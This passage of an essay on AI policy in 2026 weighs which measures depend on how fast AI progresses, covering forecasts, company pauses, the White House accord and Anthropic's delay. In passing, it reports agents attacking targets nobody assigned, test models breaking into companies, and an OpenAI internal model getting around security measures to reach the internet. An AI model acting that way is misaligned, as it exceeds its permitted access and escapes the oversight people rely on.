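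They also wrote that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI has since reported that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof is correct, the prediction can be right only if mathematics doesn't count as science or if the people who chose the problem and set up the system did an important part of the work. The expectation that AI would mostly be a tool, unable to work alone for long, also looks doubtful after the Hugging Face attack, in which agents went after targets nobody had given them.

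Narayanan and Kapoor probably no longer agree with the *AI 2027* team about dates either. In 2025 the team agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would arrive after 2028, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. By November 2026 their group thought there was about an even chance that AI of roughly that level would exist before 2028. The policies the two sides agreed on don't depend on those dates, so both can still support them without a shared forecast.

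### Which measures depend on pace

The table sorts common proposals by how much their value depends on how fast one expects AI to progress. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments on both sides.

| Measure | Main benefit if progress is slow | Main benefit if progress is fast | Dependence on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Customers and researchers can check companies' claims | Outsiders can notice an acceleration before a release | Low |
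| Government expertise | Officials write better rules and buy better products | Officials can act within weeks | Low |
| Incident reporting | Companies learn from each other's accidents | Companies learn before they train the next model | Low |
| Audits | Auditors find faults before customers do | Auditors can stop risky internal use, if they keep up | Low to medium |
| Security | Companies protect customers and trade secrets | Nobody can steal a model that its developer is holding back | Medium |
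| Labour policy | Workers have time to retrain | Workers have an income if many lose their jobs at once | Medium |
| A pause | Little, and useful products arrive later | Researchers and governments gain time before a dangerous threshold | High |

People who expect slow AI progress and people who expect fast progress can both want incident reporting, for different reasons. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by AI systems that companies were testing. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, and Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models when its staff reviewed 141,000 test runs. Someone who expects slow progress would want the affected companies to be told sooner. Someone who expects fast progress would worry that rivals could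 train several more models with the same fault during a four-month delay like Google's.

Some form of security and labour policy makes sense at any pace of AI progress, but the expected pace affects which form is worth funding. Every AI company needs ordinary protection against hackers. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service is expensive and slows staff down, and it is worth most to people who think the models will soon be decisive. Retraining suits a slow change in the labour market, but in a fast one workers would need money within weeks. Governments could also use a trigger, such as a law passed now that raises unemployment benefits automatically if job losses exceed some level, which would cost little if the losses never came.

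### Decisions up to September 2026

A company that expects fast AI progress won't necessarily support slowing down. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February because of competition. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. When a promise to pause depends on AI reaching a certain capability, people don't have to agree on when that will happen, but the company must still be willing to keep the promise when a rival is close behind.

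Discussion of pace resumed in July, when AI company staff published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei used the phrase in a September essay and linked to a website of the same name. His essay is the clearest case of a company leader citing the speed of progress as a reason to slow down, though he gave equal weight to the Hugging Face attack.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support for the plan. Altman also promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk replied with only three words and that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan.

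President Trump refused to slow AI down. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He was arguing about competition there, without denying that AI is moving fast. If anything, he was assuming that AI will be enormously important. China also objected on competitive grounds. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Better evidence of acceleration might therefore make either government keener to race.

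On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which doesn't require slowing AI development. The accord, described in the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It suits a president who doesn't want to lose the AI race and companies that want to look responsible, and they could sign it without agreeing on how fast AI will advance.

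OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, were reactions to evidence that it couldn't fully control its models. It stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer, after the Hugging Face attack. In September it delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security measures and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Later that month it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Someone who expected progress to be slow could have made the same decision in each case.

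### The position in December 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will use the time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with the results.

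Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". By his account, only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, so the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Investors didn't seem alarmed. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.

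Constantin also writes that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and that it has moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security and is now moving more than 100 others. Anthropic says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

The most unusual measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model in research meant to improve future ones. This has little effect on research at present, because researchers can continue with the previous model, but it would matter much more in an intelligence explosion. If each new model has to wait two weeks before it can help build the next, there can be at most 26 rounds of self-improvement in a year, however capable the models become. This makes it one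 of the few measures that tighten automatically as progress speeds up, without anyone having to forecast the pace. But the limit doesn't bind other companies. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models.

In OpenAI's statement the same day, Altman and Brockman went further in one respect by calling for limits, adjusted over time, on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Their reason is less about speed than about keeping people in control of their own future. Such a limit would need a scale for comparing the intelligence of people and machines, and no existing test provides one. Lotz notes that both companies acknowledge that slowing down would hurt them competitively, which helps to explain why both are asking for rules that would bind everyone.

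States have done most of the legislating so far. Illinois has a law on AI audits, which both camps supported in the joint essay, so lawmakers could justify it without settling the argument about pace. Congress has been debating whether a federal law should override state laws like this one. Amodei thinks a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. His five principles for it are risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The risk assessments would take place whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, so they would also cover models that the public never sees.

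Party politics may influence which policies are adopted more than any evidence about the pace of AI progress does. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, after midterm elections in which voters showed their unhappiness about AI. Voters' worries include lost jobs, cyberattacks and extinction, and most of these don't depend on a fast takeoff. Congress could pass a bill that the White House doesn't welcome.
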